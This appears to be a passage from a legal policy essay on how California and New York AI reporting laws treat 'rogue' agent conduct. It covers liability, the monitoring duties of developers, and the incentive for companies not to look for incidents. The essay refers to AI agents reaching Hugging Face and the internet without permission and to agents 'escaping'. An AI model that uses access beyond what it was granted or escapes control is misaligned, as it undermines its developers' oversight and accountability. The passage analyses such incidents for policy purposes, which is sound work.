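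Khlaaf is right that the word "rogue" can mislead, and a faulty reward function is the developer's responsibility. But that description omits the legally relevant fact that OpenAI gave its agents no access to Hugging Face. A statute can treat an agent as having exceeded its permission without implying that the agent is to blame, just as a rule about runaway trains doesn't imply that the train is at fault.

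It also matters what the category is for. In every reporting law above, the developer has to file the report, so calling an incident a loss of control gives the company more to do. A report could even weaken its defence in a later lawsuit. A company that told California in May that its agents were getting onto the internet without permission could hardly tell a jury that nobody could have foreseen an escape in July. (The reports are exempt from public records requests, so a claimant would probably have to obtain them through the lawsuit.)

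Treating rogue conduct as a separate category would be worrying if a legislature used it to excuse defendants, for example by capping damages when a system acted without instructions. California has ruled out one version of this in AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. New York's law is less reassuring, because the State Senate's amended text states that nothing in it prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. A developer might argue that the model's own unpredictable behaviour was such a "factor".

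That argument should fail, because the clause only preserves arguments a developer could already make, without making any of them valid. The clause also seems to have nothing to do with rogue conduct in particular, since the 2025 version had nearly the same wording. Still, a legislature that wanted a separate category and was worried about excuses could delete "factor" or copy California's ban.

A more serious problem is that a reporting duty, like liability, can reward companies for not looking for incidents. A California developer has to report only the incidents it discovers, so one that monitors its agents poorly will report less. Making more kinds of conduct reportable, without also requiring companies to look for it, would make this worse. This is the best argument for OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring. New York's rule about reasonable belief only partly solves the problem, because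 a company can't form a reasonable belief from logs that nobody reads.

New York may be able to widen its definition in practice without another vote by the legislature. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the state's new AI office can make rules that add reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. The office could try to require reports of escapes that hurt nobody, though a developer might argue in court that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition. California's officials have less power to do this, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.
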